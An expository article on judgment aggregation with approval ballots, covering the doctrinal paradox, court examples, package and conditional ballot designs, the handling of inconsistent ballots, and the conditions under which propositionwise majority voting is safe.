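# Approval voting and judgment aggregation with inconsistent ballots: the doctrinal paradox and the rules that respond to it

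## Approval ballots, logical constraints and the doctrinal paradox

In approval voting, each voter marks every candidate they find acceptable, without ranking them, and the candidate with the most marks wins. A committee can use the same kind of ballot to decide which propositions to adopt. Each member ticks the propositions they accept, and the committee adopts those that more than half of its members have ticked.

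Propositions, however, often depend on one another. If a court finds that a contract forbade an action and that the defendant did it, the court cannot consistently deny that the defendant broke the contract. A council may like each of three projects but have money for only two. Judgment aggregation, a field that grew out of law, philosophy and the mathematical theory of voting, studies how a group can combine its members' views on connected questions.

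Judgment aggregation differs from ordinary elections because it combines judgments rather than preferences, a distinction the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (1986) drew in *Unpacking the Court*. Two people who prefer different foods don't contradict each other, but two people who disagree about whether meat or fish is healthier do. When a parent lets children vote between the cinema and miniature golf, the votes count because they express the children's own wishes, whereas racing stewards' votes on whether one jockey cut off another count as evidence of what happened on the track. A group that adopts a set of judgments therefore commits itself to all of them being right, which is impossible if they contradict each other.

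### Ballots, support and constraints

An approval set, or ballot, is the set of propositions that a voter approves. It can be written as a row of ones and zeros. For propositions p, q and r, in that order, (1,0,0) means that the voter approves only p. A zero is ambiguous, because a voter who does not approve a proposition may reject it, have no opinion on it or never have read it.

Formal work on the subject distinguishes these cases. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002), a person who says "no" to p has not yet judged that p is false; to do so, they must also say "yes" to the negation of p. *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues* (Camps, Mora and Saumell 2010) gives a proposition and its negation separate degrees of belief between 0 and 1. A sum below 1 means that information is missing, and a sum above 1 means that there is a contradiction.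 An approval ballot that lists only p gives a degree of belief for p but none for its negation.

The support of a proposition is the number or share of voters who approve it. Propositionwise majority is the rule that accepts each proposition p exactly when v(p) > 1/2, where v(p) is the share of voters who approve p, regardless of the results for the other propositions.

A constraint is a condition that an acceptable position must meet. It may come from logic, law, a budget or a conflict between arguments. In the literature on courts, it is called the doctrine. A ballot or a collective outcome is consistent if it meets the constraint, so whether it is consistent depends on which constraint applies. If p, q and r are unrelated statements, a person can approve p and q but not r without contradiction. The same ballot becomes inconsistent once a rule of law requires r whenever p and q hold. Dietrich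 and List (2009) formalized this dependence in *The problem of constrained judgment aggregation*, with legal doctrine and budget limits as examples.

### A court with three judges

The standard example is a breach-of-contract case, which List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, sets out with three propositions:

- p: the contract obliged the defendant not to do a certain action.
- q: the defendant went ahead and did it.
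- r: the law holds the defendant liable for breaking the contract.

The constraint is "r if and only if p and q", where p and q are the premises and r is the conclusion. Four of the eight possible ballots meet this constraint: (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0). Three judges each cast a different one of these four.

| | p: obligation | q: action | r: liability | Meets the constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
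| Judge 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Judge 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Judge 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Support | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | |
| Propositionwise majority | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

No judge has made a mistake in reasoning, yet the majority position is that the contract forbade the action, that the defendant did it, and that the defendant is not liable. This is the doctrinal paradox, in which consistent individual judgments produce an inconsistent propositionwise majority. It arises because different majorities approve the two premises. Judges 1 and 2 approve p, judges 1 and 3 approve q, and only judge 1 approves both and therefore r.

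Camps and colleagues describe every possible court of this kind with four numbers. Let x, y, z and u be the shares of judges who cast (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0). Then

v(p) = x + y, v(q) = x + z, v(r) = x.

Since the conclusion never has more support than either premise, a majority for r always brings majorities for p and q with it. The trouble can only run the other way, with both premises above one half and the conclusion at or below it. A little algebra shows how far apart they can drift. The four shares add up to 1, so

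v(r) = v(p) + v(q) − 1 + u.

If the support for the two premises adds up to more than 150 per cent (say 80 per cent each), a majority must also support the conclusion, so the paradox cannot occur. It can occur only if the premises pass by modest margins and the two majorities are not made up of exactly the same people. This result holds only if every ballot is consistent.

Kornhauser and Sager (2004) note in *The Many as One* that the paradox can in principle arise in any group of three or more making a decision with at least two parts, but that in most court cases the method of counting makes no difference to the result.

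### From courts to groups in general

List's review credits the contract case to Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 article, but there is an earlier example in this literature, a criminal appeal that they describe near the end of that article. The defendant appeals on two grounds: that the police coerced his confession, and that the court selected the jury improperly. Either ground would suffice to reverse the conviction. Judge A accepts only the complaint about the confession, judge B accepts only the complaint about the jury, and judge C accepts neither. If the judges vote on each ground separately, they reject both by two to one and uphold the conviction, even though A and B would each have reversed it sitting alone. Kornhauser and Sager thought this result unfair to the defendant, but they also saw a possible advantage, since a court that votes ground by ground may find it easier to keep its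 case law coherent.

The contract case came later, in Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and the Many* (1993). Kornhauser had already named the paradox in a 1992 article. These legal scholars saw the problem as a clash between two ways of counting votes. A court can vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, or vote on the conclusion alone, and the two procedures may decide the same case differently even when the judges' views are the same.

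In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit (2001) extended the problem beyond the courts. In one of his examples, the employees of a company they own must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious and the safety measure effective, and their votes can fall as the three judges' did. Pettit called this the "discursive dilemma". He chose "discursive" because the problem needs no legal doctrine, only a group that decides on the basis of reasons, and "dilemma" because the group faces a choice between two unattractive options, not a paradox in the strict sense. It can follow the majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, or keep its position coherent and overrule the majority on some question.

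List and Pettit's version of the workplace example has three premises: the danger is serious, the measure is effective, and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers rejects a different premise. Two of the three workers therefore accept each premise, but none supports the pay sacrifice that the premises jointly call for. A group that voted on the premises and drew the conclusion from them would adopt a measure that every member opposes.

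List and Pettit focused more on the contradictory set of propositions in such cases than on the clash between the two procedures. Majority voting on each proposition can turn rational individual positions into an irrational collective one, and they proved that the same problem arises for a whole class of rules that resemble majority voting. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, regards this change of emphasis as small in appearance but large in its consequences. Checking whether a set of accepted propositions is consistent does not require sorting them into premises and conclusions. Mongin grants that this may simplify too much for legal purposes, where the distinction matters.

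List gives an example in which the propositions are linked only by ordinary logic, not by a statute. A government votes on "we can afford a budget deficit", "if we can afford a budget deficit, we should spend more on health care", and "we should spend more on health care". A third of its members accept all three statements, a third accept only the first, and a third accept only the second. Two-thirds of the members therefore accept the first statement and two-thirds accept the second, but two-thirds reject the third, which follows from the first two.

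The Marquis de Condorcet had found the same pattern in elections in 1785. Suppose three voters rank three candidates a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Two of the three then prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so the majority preference forms a cycle. Camps and colleagues show that this is the court's problem in another form, with propositions such as "a is preferable to b" and the constraint that preferences must form an order without cycles. The French mathematician Georges Guilbaud had already concluded in 1952 that, in general, majority rule can produce a combination of answers that the logical relations between the questions rule out. In law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, Poisson seems to have pointed out a problem with this structure in 1837, and the Italian legal theorist Vacca did so in 1921.

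### Consistent voters and inconsistent voters

In all these examples, the individuals are consistent and only the majority is not. Voters can also break the constraint themselves, but this failure has different causes. *I Vote This Way Because I'm Wrong* (Rogers, 1991) analyses United States Supreme Court cases of both kinds.

In *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon Co.* (1969), the federal labour board had ordered an employer to give unions a list of its employees. To overturn the order, the Court had to find both that the board had adopted the underlying rule improperly and that this flaw invalidated the order. Six of the nine justices accepted the first premise and five accepted the second, but only two accepted both, so the order stood. Each justice voted in line with his own analysis, which makes the case a real example of the doctrinal paradox.

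In *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas Co.* (1989), one justice cast a ballot that broke the constraint. A state could be liable for clean-up costs under a federal pollution statute if the statute allowed such suits (p) and the Constitution permitted Congress to allow them (q). Four justices accepted both premises, three accepted neither, Justice Scalia accepted only p, and Justice White accepted only q. By his own reasoning White should have voted against liability, but he voted for it, explaining that the majority had decided the question of the statute against him and that he accepted its judgment. In the notation of the three-judge court, his ballot was (0,1,1).

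In *Union Gas*, White's vote was inconsistent with his own analysis, but it made the Court's majority judgments consistent. Each of the three propositions had five votes out of nine, so the propositionwise majority was (1,1,1). Had White followed his analysis, the third proposition would have had only four votes, and the majority would have been the inconsistent (1,1,0). A clerk who checked every ballot against the constraint before the count would have rejected White's but none of those in *Wyman-Gordon*.

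White's vote was deliberate and very unusual. Rogers looked at some 150 earlier cases in which a justice could have deferred to colleagues in this way and found none who had, except apparently in six further cases. It has also happened outside the Supreme Court. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes an antitrust appeal before three federal judges whose views matched the textbook table exactly. Judge Fuentes thought that the plaintiff had standing to sue and that the defendant's claim of immunity failed; Judge Greenberg accepted only the first point and Judge Ambro only the second. Ambro recognised the situation as a "voting paradox" and voted with the majority on each issue, against his own view of how the case should end. An approval set that breaks the constraint can therefore be deliberate rather than careless.

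Much of the theory excludes inconsistent or incomplete ballots. The standard model allows any combination of individual judgments, provided that each person's judgments are consistent and complete. Complete means that the person accepts either the proposition or its negation on every issue. Theorems proved under that assumption don't directly apply to approval ballots when some voters contradict themselves and others leave much of the ballot blank.

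### Constraints on ballots and constraints on outcomes

Whether a ballot such as White's should count as defective depends on who must satisfy the constraint. In *Judgment Aggregation with Rationality and Feasibility Constraints*, Endriss (2018) distinguishes rationality constraints, which individual voters satisfy, from feasibility constraints, which the collective decision must meet and which need not be the same.

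Endriss illustrates this with a council of five that votes on funding a school, a theatre and a car park. Each councillor should support at least one project, and the council cannot afford all three. The ballots are (0,0,1), (1,1,1), (1,0,1), (1,1,0) and (0,1,1), so every councillor meets the condition. The school and the theatre each get three votes and the car park gets four, so the propositionwise majority funds all three and exceeds the budget. The councillor who approved all three did nothing wrong, since he was judging which projects deserve money, not drawing up a budget.

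The majority outcome can still exceed the budget even if every voter's ballot must stay within it. When three councillors each approve a different pair of projects, (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (0,1,1), every ballot is within the budget, but all three projects win by two votes to one.

In the contract case, it is natural to apply the constraint to both the judges' individual judgments and the court's decision, since a judge or court that finds both premises true and denies liability has misapplied the law. But an organiser can require a consistent outcome without requiring consistent ballots, and may have little choice but to accept inconsistent ones when the public casts approval ballots.

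### The running example: five judges

Two more judges now join the court. Each of them approves both premises and leaves the conclusion unticked.

| | p: obligation | q: action | r: liability | Meets the constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Judge 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Judge 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Judge 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Judge 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Support | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | |
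| Propositionwise majority | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

The majority position is again (1,1,0), but this is not a doctrinal paradox in the strict sense, because two of the judges are themselves inconsistent. The totals alone show that at least two ballots break the constraint. If four of five judges approve p and four approve q, at least three must approve both, and if those three were consistent they would also approve r, but only one judge does. In the three-judge court, the totals give no evidence of inconsistent ballots, because at least one judge must approve both premises and one judge approves the conclusion.

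The totals also don't show why judges 4 and 5 did not approve r. They may have thought that liability followed so plainly that it needed no tick, had in mind a defence that the ballot did not list, or made a mistake. The court still has to give a verdict, and no consistent outcome available to it fully matches more than one of the five ballots.

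## Designing the ballot and handling approval sets that break the constraint

Judges 4 and 5 could break the constraint because their ballot had a separate box for each proposition. The court could instead have printed only the positions the law allows, or let judges approve one proposition on condition that another passes. Both designs require more effort from voters and vote counters, and in the contract case they can change the verdict.

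### Single propositions and whole packages

A ballot with one box per proposition is short, and anyone can add up the ticks. But a voter can fill in m boxes in 2^m ways, including ways that break the constraint.

A package is a set of answers, one for every proposition. If the court's ballot lists only the four consistent packages, (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0), nobody can submit (1,1,0). Voters approve packages as they would approve candidates in an ordinary approval vote, and the outcome is consistent because every package on the list is.

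For the three original judges, this removes the contradiction but does not produce a decision, because each judge ticks a different package and the three packages tie. Suppose judges 2 and 3, who both oppose liability, also tick (0,0,0) as a tolerable second choice. That package then wins with two votes, although no judge believes that both premises are false. The packages exclude one another, so a judge can believe at most one of them, and a second tick can only mean that the judge would tolerate that answer. Package approval therefore suits a council choosing projects better than a court establishing facts.

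A package ballot also gives voters no way to express a view that the list leaves out. A judge who has an unlisted defence in mind, or a voter who rejects the rule linking the premises to the conclusion, has to pick a position they do not hold or leave the form blank, and the organiser never learns why.

The list can also become very long. A constraint shortens it, but if k premises can each be true or false and together settle one conclusion, 2^k packages remain, or 1,024 for ten premises. Endriss (2024), in *Voting in Combinatorial Domains*, calculates that if 20 voters each choose one of 1,024 packages, there is a chance of about 83 per cent that no package gets more than one vote, and the winner then depends on the tie-breaking rule. This is close to a worst case, because the calculation assumes that voters choose at random, whereas real voters tend to make similar choices.

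Letting voters tick several packages would make ties rarer, but only if they worked through a thousand lines. Asking them to rank the packages is worse, since even six yes-or-no questions give 64 packages, which can be ranked in about 1.27 × 10^89 ways. Somebody could shorten the list beforehand, but Endriss objects that this gives that person undue power. This is less of a problem for the court than for most organisers, because the law fixes its list.

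### Packages in referendums

In *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker turned to packages because of a difficulty voters face in referendums. Suppose one proposition lengthens prison sentences and another builds new prisons. A voter may want both, but prefer to leave sentences unchanged if no new prisons are built. That voter has to mark the first proposition without knowing whether the second will pass.

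Brams and colleagues call such preferences dependent. With two propositions there are 24 ways to rank the four possible results, and 16 of them are dependent. With three propositions, all but 384 of the 40,320 rankings are dependent. These counts give every ranking equal weight, so they don't measure how many real voters have dependent preferences.

In 1990, California put 28 propositions to its voters, including three environmental measures on forests, water projects and parks. In Los Angeles County, the forest and park measures won and the water measure lost. Only 5.9 per cent of voters there had chosen that combination, whereas 25.8 per cent had voted for all three measures and 25.3 per cent against all three. The result broke no constraint, since a state can pay for parks without paying for water projects.

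A combination can win even if no voter chose it. In a companion paper on this "vote-aggregation paradox", Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker report that none of about 1.8 million Los Angeles voters had marked the winning answer on all 28 propositions. This is hardly surprising with 268 million possible combinations, but it can also happen with three voters and three questions, as with the councillors who each approved a different pair of projects. It always happens in the doctrinal paradox, because the winning combination is inconsistent and every voter's ballot is consistent.

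For two or three related propositions, Brams and colleagues proposed a ballot that lists all four or eight combinations. Voters would either approve as many combinations as they liked or rank them under the Borda count, which gives points according to rank. Brams argues for the approval version in *Approval Voting on Bills and Propositions* (1995). With three environmental measures, for example, voters who support all three could also approve packages containing two of them, and voters who dislike passing only some of the measures could approve "all" and "none".

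Brams suggests sorting the 28 propositions into about ten groups, which would give each voter between 60 and 90 choices. Eight groups of three and two pairs, for instance, would give 72 choices. Brams concedes that deciding which propositions belong together may not be easy. He also could not tell which environmental package would have won, because the 1990 ballots recorded only one combination per voter. He favors package approval because it would let voters express more, but the Los Angeles data cannot show whether it would have led to a better result.

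Brams and Fishburn designed yes-no voting (*Yes-No Voting*, 1993) for choosing a governing coalition after a parliamentary election, though the literature sometimes presents it as another method for referendums. Each member of parliament can mark a party "yes" (the coalition must include it), "no" (the coalition must exclude it) or neither. A member supports every coalition that fits these marks, and the majority coalition with the most support gets the first chance to form a government. Brams and Fishburn (1992) had used the same kind of ballot in coalition voting, where ordinary voters also cast a party vote that determines the seats.

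When propositions replace parties, this ballot lets a voter support many packages by filling in only m lines, but it cannot express everything a package ballot can. For example, a voter who wants both propositions or neither would have to leave both lines blank, which would also support the two mixed results.

### Conditional approvals

In *Conditional and Sequential Approval Voting on Combinatorial Domains*, Barrot and Lang designed a ballot that lies between approving single propositions and approving full packages. Voters approve answers to one question depending on the answers to others, as in "B, if A passes". In one example, a group of friends is choosing a meal. A voter wants fish or a vegetarian dish, but also states which drink should go with each dish, including meat. If the group chooses meat, the voter still has a say on the drink. On a package ballot, a voter who had approved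 no meal with meat would have no say on what to drink with it.

To count these ballots, Barrot and Lang define δ(d,B) as the number of questions on which outcome d fails to satisfy ballot B. The voter above wants red wine with meat, so meat with red wine gives one disagreement and meat with white wine gives two. The conditional minisum rule chooses the feasible outcome d with the smallest total

δ(d,B₁) + δ(d,B₂) + … + δ(d,Bₙ).

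If no voter states any conditions and every outcome is feasible, the rule reduces to a separate approval vote on each question.

In the court example, using the conditional ballot settles in advance that the majorities on the premises will prevail over the majority on the verdict. Suppose that all three original judges accept the legal rule and therefore complete the third line with liability if both premises pass and no liability otherwise. Every judge is then satisfied on r as long as the verdict follows from the premises that the court adopts, so only disagreements about p and q count. The outcome (1,1,1) has two disagreements, (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) have three each, and (0,0,0) has four, so (1,1,1) wins. The defendant is liable even though two of the three judges would have found for him, because the ballot asks for the conclusion only as a consequence of the premises.

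Conditional ballots can be inconsistent too. A voter could ask for B exactly when A passes and for A exactly when B fails, so every outcome violates at least one of these conditions. Barrot and Lang show that this cannot happen if the conditions are not circular and the voter approves some answer in every case. Even then, a judge can unconditionally approve p and q and reject r. The outcome (1,1,0) would satisfy that ballot completely, but the law rules it out. The constraint therefore has to be applied separately in the count, by limiting which outcomes are feasible.

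The organiser also has to decide how to count a conditional vote that doesn't cover every case. *On the Tractability Landscape of the Conditional Minisum Approval Voting Rule* (Amanatidis, Lampis and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of the rule that counts voters as dissatisfied in any case they leave out. Someone who writes only "B, if A passes" then counts as dissatisfied on B whenever A fails, even if B fails too, so their vote on B also acts as partial support for A. Adding the question "and if A fails?" to the form avoids this.

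Conditional ballots are also hard to count. Barrot and Lang prove that deciding whether any outcome keeps the total disagreement within a given limit is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. This holds even if all questions are yes-or-no and each answer depends on at most one other. Their proof represents a logic problem as an election. For a requirement such as "x or y must be true", it adds a voter who accepts either answer on x, wants y to pass if x fails, and accepts either answer on y otherwise. That voter has one disagreement if both fail and none otherwise, so the outcome with the least total disagreement meets the most requirements.

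Amanatidis and colleagues show that, under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic puzzles, no algorithm can do much better in general than trying every outcome. This hardly matters for a court with three propositions, which has only eight outcomes to try. A computer could also try all 268 million outcomes for 28 propositions, but 60 propositions have more than 10^18.

For longer ballots, Amanatidis and colleagues propose two restrictions that make an exact count feasible and that an organiser can print on the form. The first lets voters make including an option conditional only on another being included, and leaving one out conditional only on another being left out. Voters may ask for a park if footpaths go with it, or ask to leave out candidate B if A is left out, but may not ask for one project if another fails. The second requires each voter's dependencies to run through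 a small number of questions. *On the Complexity of Winner Determination and Strategic Control in Conditional Approval* (Markakis, 2022) instead offers approximate counting methods for ballots that limit the dependencies and the number of answers a voter can approve.

### Approval voting without a fixed ballot

All these designs start from approvals, whereas Ceron and Gonzalez, in *Approval voting without ballot restrictions*, ask what follows if voters can submit anything: ticks, rankings, grades or any other signal. They prove that approval voting is the only voting rule that meets five conditions:

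- Consistency: if two separate groups of voters have any winners in common, exactly those candidates win when the groups merge.
- Unbiasedness: the rule favours no candidate and no voter.
- No single voter overrides: when one voter joins, at least one of the previous winners still wins.
- Opposite opinions: for any ballot, another voter can cast one that cancels it and leaves all candidates tied.
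- Refinement: a voter who can endorse a set of candidates can also endorse any smaller, non-empty part of it.

The first three conditions imply that the rule translates every ballot into a list of endorsed candidates and elects whoever has the most endorsements. Plurality voting, in which a voter can name only one candidate, also works this way, but the last two conditions single out approval voting. The Borda count meets every condition except the third. Voters may still submit grades from 0 to 10, but the rule has to turn them into approvals, for instance by counting every grade above 6 as an approval.

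"Consistency" in this theorem does not mean satisfying a constraint, and the candidates are not logically connected. If the court treats its four consistent packages as the candidates, the result can apply to the contract case and is a reason to prefer approving packages to ranking them. But under unbiasedness the packages are interchangeable, even though three of the four find for the defendant. The theorem also doesn't help with handling an approval set such as (1,1,0).

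### What a blank box means

The Los Angeles ballots recorded "no" votes and abstentions separately, so they show how much it can matter that a blank box on an approval ballot could mean either. On the three environmental measures, 99,176 people voted for the forest and park measures and against the water measure. Another 32,504 voted for the same two and left the water measure blank. The two groups would have cast identical approval ballots, although about a quarter of their combined members had not voted against the water measure.

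Blanks can decide the result even if the form records them separately. Brams and colleagues give an example with two propositions and seven voters. Three vote yes on both, two vote no on the first and skip the second, and two vote no on the second and skip the first. The usual count ignores blanks, so each proposition passes three to two.

A blank can instead mean that either answer is acceptable. If each ballot then gives a full vote to every combination it does not contradict, rejecting both propositions wins by four votes to three, even though nobody voted against both. If each ballot divides a single vote among those combinations, passing both wins again, by three to two. Brams and colleagues prefer dividing the vote because full votes give too much weight to people who abstain. On an approval ballot that treats a blank as rejection, both propositions would fail, each with three approvals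 out of seven.

The meaning of silence also determines which ballots are inconsistent. If silence means rejection, an approval set has to be an acceptable outcome as it stands. If silence leaves the question open, it is enough that some acceptable outcome contains everything the voter approved. The eight possible ballots in the contract case then look like this:

| Ballot | Consistent if silence means rejection? | Acceptable outcomes that contain its ticks |
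|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | Yes | 111 |
| (1,0,0) | Yes | 100, 111 |
| (0,1,0) | Yes | 010, 111 |
| (0,0,0) | Yes | 000, 100, 010, 111 |
| (1,1,0) | No | 111 |
| (1,0,1) | No | 111 |
| (0,1,1) | No | 111 |
| (0,0,1) | No | 111 |

If an unticked box leaves the question open, no ballot in the contract case is inconsistent, because any set of ticks can be extended to (1,1,1), which meets the constraint. But if a council can afford only two of three projects and the budget limit applies to the ballots, approving all three breaks the limit whatever an unticked box means.

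Treating every blank as open in the contract case would make all five judges compatible with (1,1,1), including judges 2 and 3, who each meant to reject a premise. The defendant would lose unanimously because the form gave the judges no way to record a rejection. An organiser who wants to allow "no opinion" needs a separate box for "reject".

### Why voters approve inconsistent sets

Many inconsistent approval sets probably come from boxes that voters skipped. In Los Angeles, between 7.1 and 16.3 per cent of voters abstained on each of the 28 propositions. On the three environmental measures, 12.6 per cent answered at least one and left at least one blank. No constraint applied to those measures, but skipping boxes in the contract case would turn some (1,1,1) ballots into (1,1,0).

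Other voters tick too many boxes. Some survey respondents agree with both a statement and its reverse, a tendency psychologists call acquiescence. A ballot that lists both p and "not p" can reveal this, because approving both is inconsistent whatever an unticked box means. Indiscriminate approval was rare on the Los Angeles ballots. Brams and colleagues found that 0.20 per cent of voters said yes to all 28 propositions, 1.72 per cent said no to all of them, and 1.75 per cent abstained on all of them. These uniform ballots may not be careless, since a voter can have a principled objection to every measure.

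Voters can also cast inconsistent ballots as a tactic. Justice White broke the constraint to respect his colleagues' majority, but a legislator might break it to block a decision. Brams and colleagues describe a hypothetical legislature that compares three levels of regulation in pairs. A member who wants no regulation votes no in all three contests, even though these answers form a cycle and cannot all come from one ranking. If enough members do the same, no level wins and the status quo survives, so the contradictory ballot makes sense as a vote for the status quo.

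Holding inconsistent beliefs can arguably be rational. In the preface paradox, which David Makinson introduced in 1965, an author has checked and believes every claim in a book, but writes in the preface that some errors surely remain. The claims and the preface cannot all be true, yet the author has good reason to believe each of them. If a book makes 100 independent claims and each is 99 per cent certain, the chance that all of them are true is about 37 per cent.

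The philosopher Henry Kyburg avoided the paradox by denying that someone who accepts several statements must also accept their conjunction. Most philosophers find that principle hard to give up. They can reply that the author considers each claim very probable without accepting it outright.

Judge 4's ballot may have a similar explanation. Suppose that a judge ticks any proposition they consider at least 70 per cent likely, gives each premise a probability of 80 per cent and regards the two as independent. The probability of liability is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, so the judge reports these beliefs accurately by ticking p and q but not r.

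This defence works only if the blank means that the judge is not sure enough of r. At most two of the statements p, q and "not r" can be true together, so their probabilities add up to at most 2. They therefore cannot all exceed two-thirds, and a judge with a 70 per cent threshold could not coherently accept all three. The court as a whole cannot leave r blank, because it has to decide whether the defendant is liable.

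### Discard, repair or keep

Once the ballots are in, the organiser can remove those that break the constraint, change them or count them as they are.

Discarding the ballots of judges 4 and 5 leaves the court with its original three judges. Support for each premise falls from 80 to 67 per cent, and support for the conclusion rises from 20 to 33 per cent. The remaining ballots are all consistent, so theorems that assume consistent voters apply again, but the majority position is still (1,1,0) and the paradox remains. The court also ignores two of its five members, both of whom accepted the two premises. Removing only their answers on r is less drastic but gives the same majority position, since four of five judges accept each premise and one of three finds liability.

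Discarding a ballot is easiest to defend when the ballot contradicts itself however blank boxes are interpreted (for example, by approving both a statement and its negation), the organiser announced the constraint and the penalty beforehand, and few ballots are affected. It is much harder to defend when voters skipped a box or were reporting real uncertainty, because discarding may then remove one side's supporters more often than the other's.

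Repair means replacing an inconsistent ballot with a consistent one, usually the one that needs the fewest changes. For (1,1,0) there are three equally close candidates. Adding r gives (1,1,1), removing q gives (1,0,0), and removing p gives (0,1,0). With two such ballots, the choice can decide the case:

| Judges 4 and 5 become | Votes for p, q, r | Propositionwise majority |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) and (1,1,1) | 4, 4, 3 | 111: liable |
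| (1,0,0) and (1,0,0) | 4, 2, 1 | 100: not liable |
| (0,1,0) and (0,1,0) | 2, 4, 1 | 010: not liable |
| (1,1,1) and (1,0,0) | 4, 3, 2 | 110: inconsistent |
| (1,1,1) and (0,1,0) | 3, 4, 2 | 110: inconsistent |
| (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) | 3, 3, 1 | 110: inconsistent |

A clerk could try to stay neutral by dividing each of the two ballots equally among the three repairs. Each of the three packages would then have 5/3 votes. That is one-third of the total, the same share as in the three-judge court, so dividing the ballots has the same effect as discarding them.

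Even a repair that looks unambiguous can misrepresent the voter. The ballot (0,0,1) is one change away from (0,0,0) and at least two from every other acceptable position, so the closest repair removes the vote for liability. If the voter left out the premises because they seemed obvious, the right repair is (1,1,1). Justice White's (0,1,1) was one change away from both (0,1,0), the position his analysis supported, and (1,1,1), the position of the majority to which he deferred. A clerk could not have used any measure of distance to determine which he would prefer.

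The voter is best placed to repair a ballot. A court can ask judges 4 and 5 what they meant, and an online form can point out the conflict before the voter submits. The form should offer every way to resolve it, because suggesting only the missing tick would push people towards liability. Automatic repair is defensible if the instructions left only one way to resolve the conflict. For example, if voters knew that a blank meant "no opinion" and had a separate box for rejection, ticking p and q committed them to r under the legal rule, and a clerk could tick r for them.

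The remaining option is to keep the ballots unchanged and use an aggregation rule that can handle inconsistent ones. This is natural if the constraint applies only to the outcome, as when council members may approve more projects than the council can afford. It is also the safest option if nobody knows why the ballots are inconsistent, because it neither adds to nor removes from the opinions voters expressed.

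Keeping inconsistent ballots means giving up guarantees that assume consistent voters. In the five-judge court, the two premises have a combined support of 160 per cent, above the 150 per cent that rules out the paradox among consistent voters, yet only one judge in five approves liability. An organiser who keeps such ballots should report how many there are and check whether discarding or repairing them would change the result. For the five judges, the result is (1,1,0) whether the court counts the ballots unchanged, discards the two inconsistent ones or divides those two equally among their repairs, so it still needs another way to reach a consistent verdict.

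## What a separate count of each proposition can guarantee

The simplest way to count the ballots is to decide each proposition on its own support. In the contract case, this can produce a contradiction even when every judge is consistent. With some other constraints it never does, and an organiser can often tell before the vote which kind applies.

In this section, a statement is a proposition or its negation, and an unticked box counts as approval of the negation unless otherwise noted. So Judge 2, who cast (1,0,0), approves p, "not q" and "not r".

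### Constraints under which majority voting is safe

A set of statements is minimally inconsistent if its members cannot all be true together under the constraint, but dropping any one removes the conflict. In the contract case, {p, q, not r} is such a set. So are {r, not p}, {r, not q} and every pair of a proposition and its negation.

If every voter is consistent, majorities never approve two statements that contradict each other. Suppose r and "not p" are contradictory. If more than half of the voters approve r and more than half approve "not p", at least one voter approves both, which a consistent voter cannot do.

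Three majorities may have no voter in common. For example, three equal groups of voters can each reject a different statement from a minimally inconsistent set of three and approve the other two. Every voter is consistent, because dropping any one statement removes the conflict, yet two-thirds of the voters approve each statement. For the set {p, q, not r}, the ballots are (0,1,0), (1,0,0) and (1,1,1), as in the three-judge court. With a larger minimally inconsistent set, each group rejects a different one of three statements and everyone approves the rest.

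With consistent voters, majority voting is therefore safe if no minimally inconsistent set has more than two members, and otherwise it can fail. Nehring and Puppe proved this while studying a related problem, how to design voting rules that reward honesty. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) derives it as a special case of a theorem about voting thresholds and finds exceptions for groups of two and four. In a court of four, a majority takes three votes. If three jointly inconsistent statements each had at least three votes, at most three approvals would be missing, so at least one of the four judges would have approved all three statements and been inconsistent. But a court of four can tie. With the ballots (1,1,1), (1,1,1), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), both premises pass by three votes to one, but liability is undecided at two votes each.

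| Constraint | A minimally inconsistent set of the largest size | Is majority voting safe? |
|---|---|---|
| If A passes, B must pass | A, not B | Yes |
| A and B cannot both pass | A, B | Yes |
| At least one of A, B and C must pass | not A, not B, not C | No |
| At most two of A, B and C can pass | A, B, C | No |
| r if and only if p and q | p, q, not r | No |
| Preferences over a, b and c must not form a cycle | a over b, b over c, c over a | No |

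A small change to the constraint can make majority voting safe. If the law treated obligation and action as necessary but not sufficient for liability, (1,1,0) would be an acceptable outcome, and the constraint would consist of two conditions, "r only if p" and "r only if q".

This suggests a practical test, which follows from Endriss's analysis. Majority voting is safe if the constraint can be written as a list of conditions that each mention at most two propositions, because combining such conditions never creates a new one that needs three. For example, "a footpath needs a park" and "a park needs drainage" together imply that a footpath needs drainage, which again mentions only two. The test can be very hard for long lists of complicated formulas. Endriss (2016), in the handbook chapter *Judgment Aggregation*, places it in a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder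 than the NP-complete ones.

### Opinions that keep the majority consistent

Even under an unsafe constraint, the majority outcome is consistent if the voters' opinions follow certain patterns. In one pattern, which List calls unidimensional alignment, the voters can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, all supporters are on one side and all opponents on the other. With an odd number of voters, the majority then agrees with the middle voter on every proposition, so the outcome is consistent if the middle voter's opinions are.

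The three judges cannot form such a line. Only judge 1 approves r, only judge 2 rejects q, and only judge 3 rejects p, so all three would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends.

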